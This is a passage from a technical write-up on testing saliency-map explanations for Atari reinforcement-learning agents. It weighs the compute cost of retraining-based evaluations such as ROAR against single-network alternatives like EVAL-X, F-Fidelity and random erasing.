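The paper concludes from the wide ranges that some frames matter more than others. But each mask had only one imitator, and training the same imitator ten times on identical data could also produce a wide range of returns. Behavioral cloning on the full BeamRider data scored more than twice as much as the expert it copied, which looks wrong or at least very lucky.

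The block scores are probably very noisy too. Suppose each mask hides half the blocks, the blocks' effects on the return simply add up, and these effects explain all the variation between imitators. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns, the typical effect of one block among 2,000 is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{4}{2000}} \approx 0.045\,\sigma$$

With 100 masks, about 50 imitators are trained with a given block and 50 without it. The difference between the two groups' average returns has a standard error of $0.2\,\sigma$, more than four times the effect. Even with 2,500 imitators, the standard error would be $0.04\,\sigma$, about as large as the effect. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found no visible pattern in where the important frames fell, but noise would also produce that result.

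The scores still contain some information. In Breakout and BeamRider, imitators trained on the top-ranked half of the frames did significantly better than those trained on the bottom half. In Space Invaders, the same was true of the top and bottom 10%. The earlier version also reports that GAIL learned about as well from frames ranked highly by behavioral cloning as from those it had ranked highly itself. A fast imitator might therefore be able to rank frames in place of a slow one.

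R2RISE shows that researchers can retrain Atari players thousands of times, at least when the players learn by imitation from 20,000 frames. But it explains which data are useful for training, not what an existing agent looks at. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues consider it impractical for models that take days to train.

### What retraining would cost

Suppose a tester compares seven saliency methods at five removal levels, with three random seeds each. This requires 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 training runs per game. A random ranking would add 15 more.

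In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) trained a DQN-type agent on 200 million Atari frames in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC, compared with 35 hours for Rainbow, an older algorithm. At 12 hours each, 105 runs would take about 52 days on one such PC. On Procgen, their agent took 8 hours per run, so 105 runs would take 35 days.

Newer software can be much faster. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that thousands of copies run in parallel on a graphics processor. A PPO agent that learns from pixels completes 100 million steps in under an hour on one A100, so 105 runs would take less than five days. The original agent would have to be trained in JAXtari too, because small differences from the original games prevent agents from transferring directly.

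Agents with memory take longer to train. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) reports 20 hours for 200 million frames on a desktop PC, so 105 runs would take 2,100 hours. That is a lot of compute but feasible, since the paper's own experiments used 17,373 GPU-hours.

The maps can cost far more than the training. Every new agent visits different states, so the frozen agent has to make new maps throughout every run. In Huber and colleagues' benchmark, the slowest settings took about three seconds per map. Suppose each run lasts 10 million frames, with one map per frame. The table compares this speed with an assumed one millisecond for a fast method, when the program computes one map at a time:

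| Retraining | Maps needed | At 3 seconds per map | At 1 millisecond per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run in the masked game | 10 million | 347 days | 2.8 hours |
| 105 runs in the masked game | 1.05 billion | 100 years | 12 days |
| 105 runs of imitation | 350,000 | 12 days | 6 minutes |

Imitation needs 3,000 times fewer maps because, for each method, all removal levels and seeds can use the same 50,000 recorded frames. Training is also much shorter.

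A gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it plausibly takes a millisecond or less, and a graphics processor can compute many maps at once. Testing only gradient methods would therefore make retraining in the masked game feasible, but it would exclude RISE, LIME and other slow methods from the comparison.

A learned explainer such as SSINet or VisionMask is also fast, because once trained it produces each map in one pass. A tester could train a network to imitate the maps of a slow method, but the test would then evaluate the imitation along with the method. An explainer trained on the original agent's frames may produce poor maps in the unfamiliar states that a new agent visits.

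JAXtari makes a simpler version possible because researchers can edit the code of its games, including how objects look. A tester could average each map over whole objects and make the top-ranked object invisible throughout training. Training would not require running a frozen agent, and the object's absence would not reveal the current state, because it would be missing from every frame. This would test a ranking of objects for the whole game rather than a map for a particular frame, and it would still test a new agent.

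### Training once for every map

ROAR needs so many runs because it trains a separate network for every method and removal level. A single network trained with randomly masked frames could work for all of them. Random masks would also prevent the shape of the mask from leaking information.

#### A separate network trained on masked frames

EVAL-X, the separate classifier of Jethani and colleagues, works this way. They tested it on chest X-rays with two almost equally common diagnoses. From the regions L2X selected, L2X's own predictor was right 75.0% of the time and EVAL-X only 54.0%, so most of L2X's apparent success came from encoding its predicted diagnosis in the choice of regions.

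An EVAL-X network for an agent would learn to predict the original agent's action from randomly masked frames. The original agent would only supply the labels, so the evaluation would test the new network instead. With enough data and capacity, this network would estimate the same averages over matching frames as Beechey and Şimşek's network, so it would also assign importance to correlated features that the agent ignores.

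The random masks would need to change. EVAL-X hides each pixel with a 50% chance, so on a screen of 7,056 pixels it nearly always hides between 48% and 52% of them, and the network would hardly ever be trained on a frame with 10% or 90% missing. Whole objects would also almost never disappear, since the chance of hiding all of a 20-pixel paddle is about one in a million. Hiding patches of different sizes at different rates would prepare the network better for the masks in a deletion curve.

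Random masks do not prevent every kind of cheating either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built fake explanations for film reviews by picking ten words or word pieces that usually go with the label a model had predicted. EVAL-X recovered the predicted label 83.7% of the time, although the explanations used nothing about the model except its answer. Likewise, whenever an agent moved right, a map could show only the parts of the screen that suggest "right", whatever actually caused the move.

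#### A fine-tuned copy of the agent

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, start from the original network instead. They fine-tune a copy on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of the features missing at random. During the test, they remove a random part of the top-ranked features and never exceed that limit. If a map marks $s$ of the $P$ pixels as important and the tester wants to remove a share $\alpha$ of them, the number removed is

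$$n = \min(\alpha s,\ \beta P)$$

The score is the resulting loss of accuracy.

To check the method, they took maps from established saliency methods and added increasing amounts of noise, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. They then correlated each test's results with the correct ranking, where −1 is ideal when the most important pixels go first. These are the results for image classifiers:

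| Dataset and original map | Without retraining | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backward, with the noisiest near the top. F-Fidelity did much better, though not perfectly. These tests are useful because the correct ranking is known, but they only show that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, which is easier than distinguishing between two reasonable maps from different methods.

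For an agent, the tester would fine-tune a copy to keep choosing the original's actions on masked frames. The copy is closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, but it should at least choose the same actions as the original on intact frames. Even if it does, it may have learned during fine-tuning to use backup cues that the original ignored.

Removing only some of the top-ranked pixels can also make the test underestimate how much a small object matters in a game. If the test removes half of them at random, a ball of 2 by 2 pixels disappears completely in only about one draw in 16. The copy can usually still see part of the ball, and removing whole patches would help prevent this.

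#### Agents that accept masks from the start

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use the same model for testing and deployment, which avoids a mismatch between the two. While fine-tuning the model for its task, they mask a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in half of each batch and leave the other half intact. They also run a statistical test on the model's internal activations to check whether the masked texts are out of distribution.

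After each removal, Madsen and colleagues recompute which of the remaining words matter most. This would help with agents that can fall back on a second cue, because a new map made after the ball is removed can highlight the arrow, which the first map did not.

Madsen and colleagues' method may not transfer easily to agents. They argue that it works because language models have far more capacity than their task needs, and because the models they used had already learned to fill in missing words. A small Atari network lacks this spare capacity and hasn't learned to fill in missing parts of its input.

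The equivalent for an agent would be random erasing during reinforcement learning. For a DQN, the program could hide random patches in half of the frame stacks in each training batch, but compute the target Q-values from intact frames so that the masks don't add noise to the targets. The agent would play on intact frames and also learn to estimate Q-values when parts of the frames are missing. If people then use this agent, deletion and insertion curves test the agent itself, and only one training run is needed.

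Two related methods, both designed to make agents ignore distracting backgrounds, suggest that agents can learn from masked frames. In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent trains on frames masked by its own saliency maps. The early maps look random, so the masks at first hide pixels scattered over the whole screen, but the agent still learns. *MaDi* (2023) trains a separate network to mask the frames, using only the critic's error as a signal. Neither method is ideal for preparing an agent for a fair test of saliency maps, because the agent gets used to one kind of mask, and maps that produce similar masks would have an advantage.

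Random erasing does not have this bias, but it can change what the agent learns. A Pong agent trained on frames where the ball is often erased may learn to rely more on the opponent's paddle, so its maps and curves may differ from those of an ordinary agent. Random erasing also cannot be used to evaluate an agent that has already been trained, because retraining produces a different agent.
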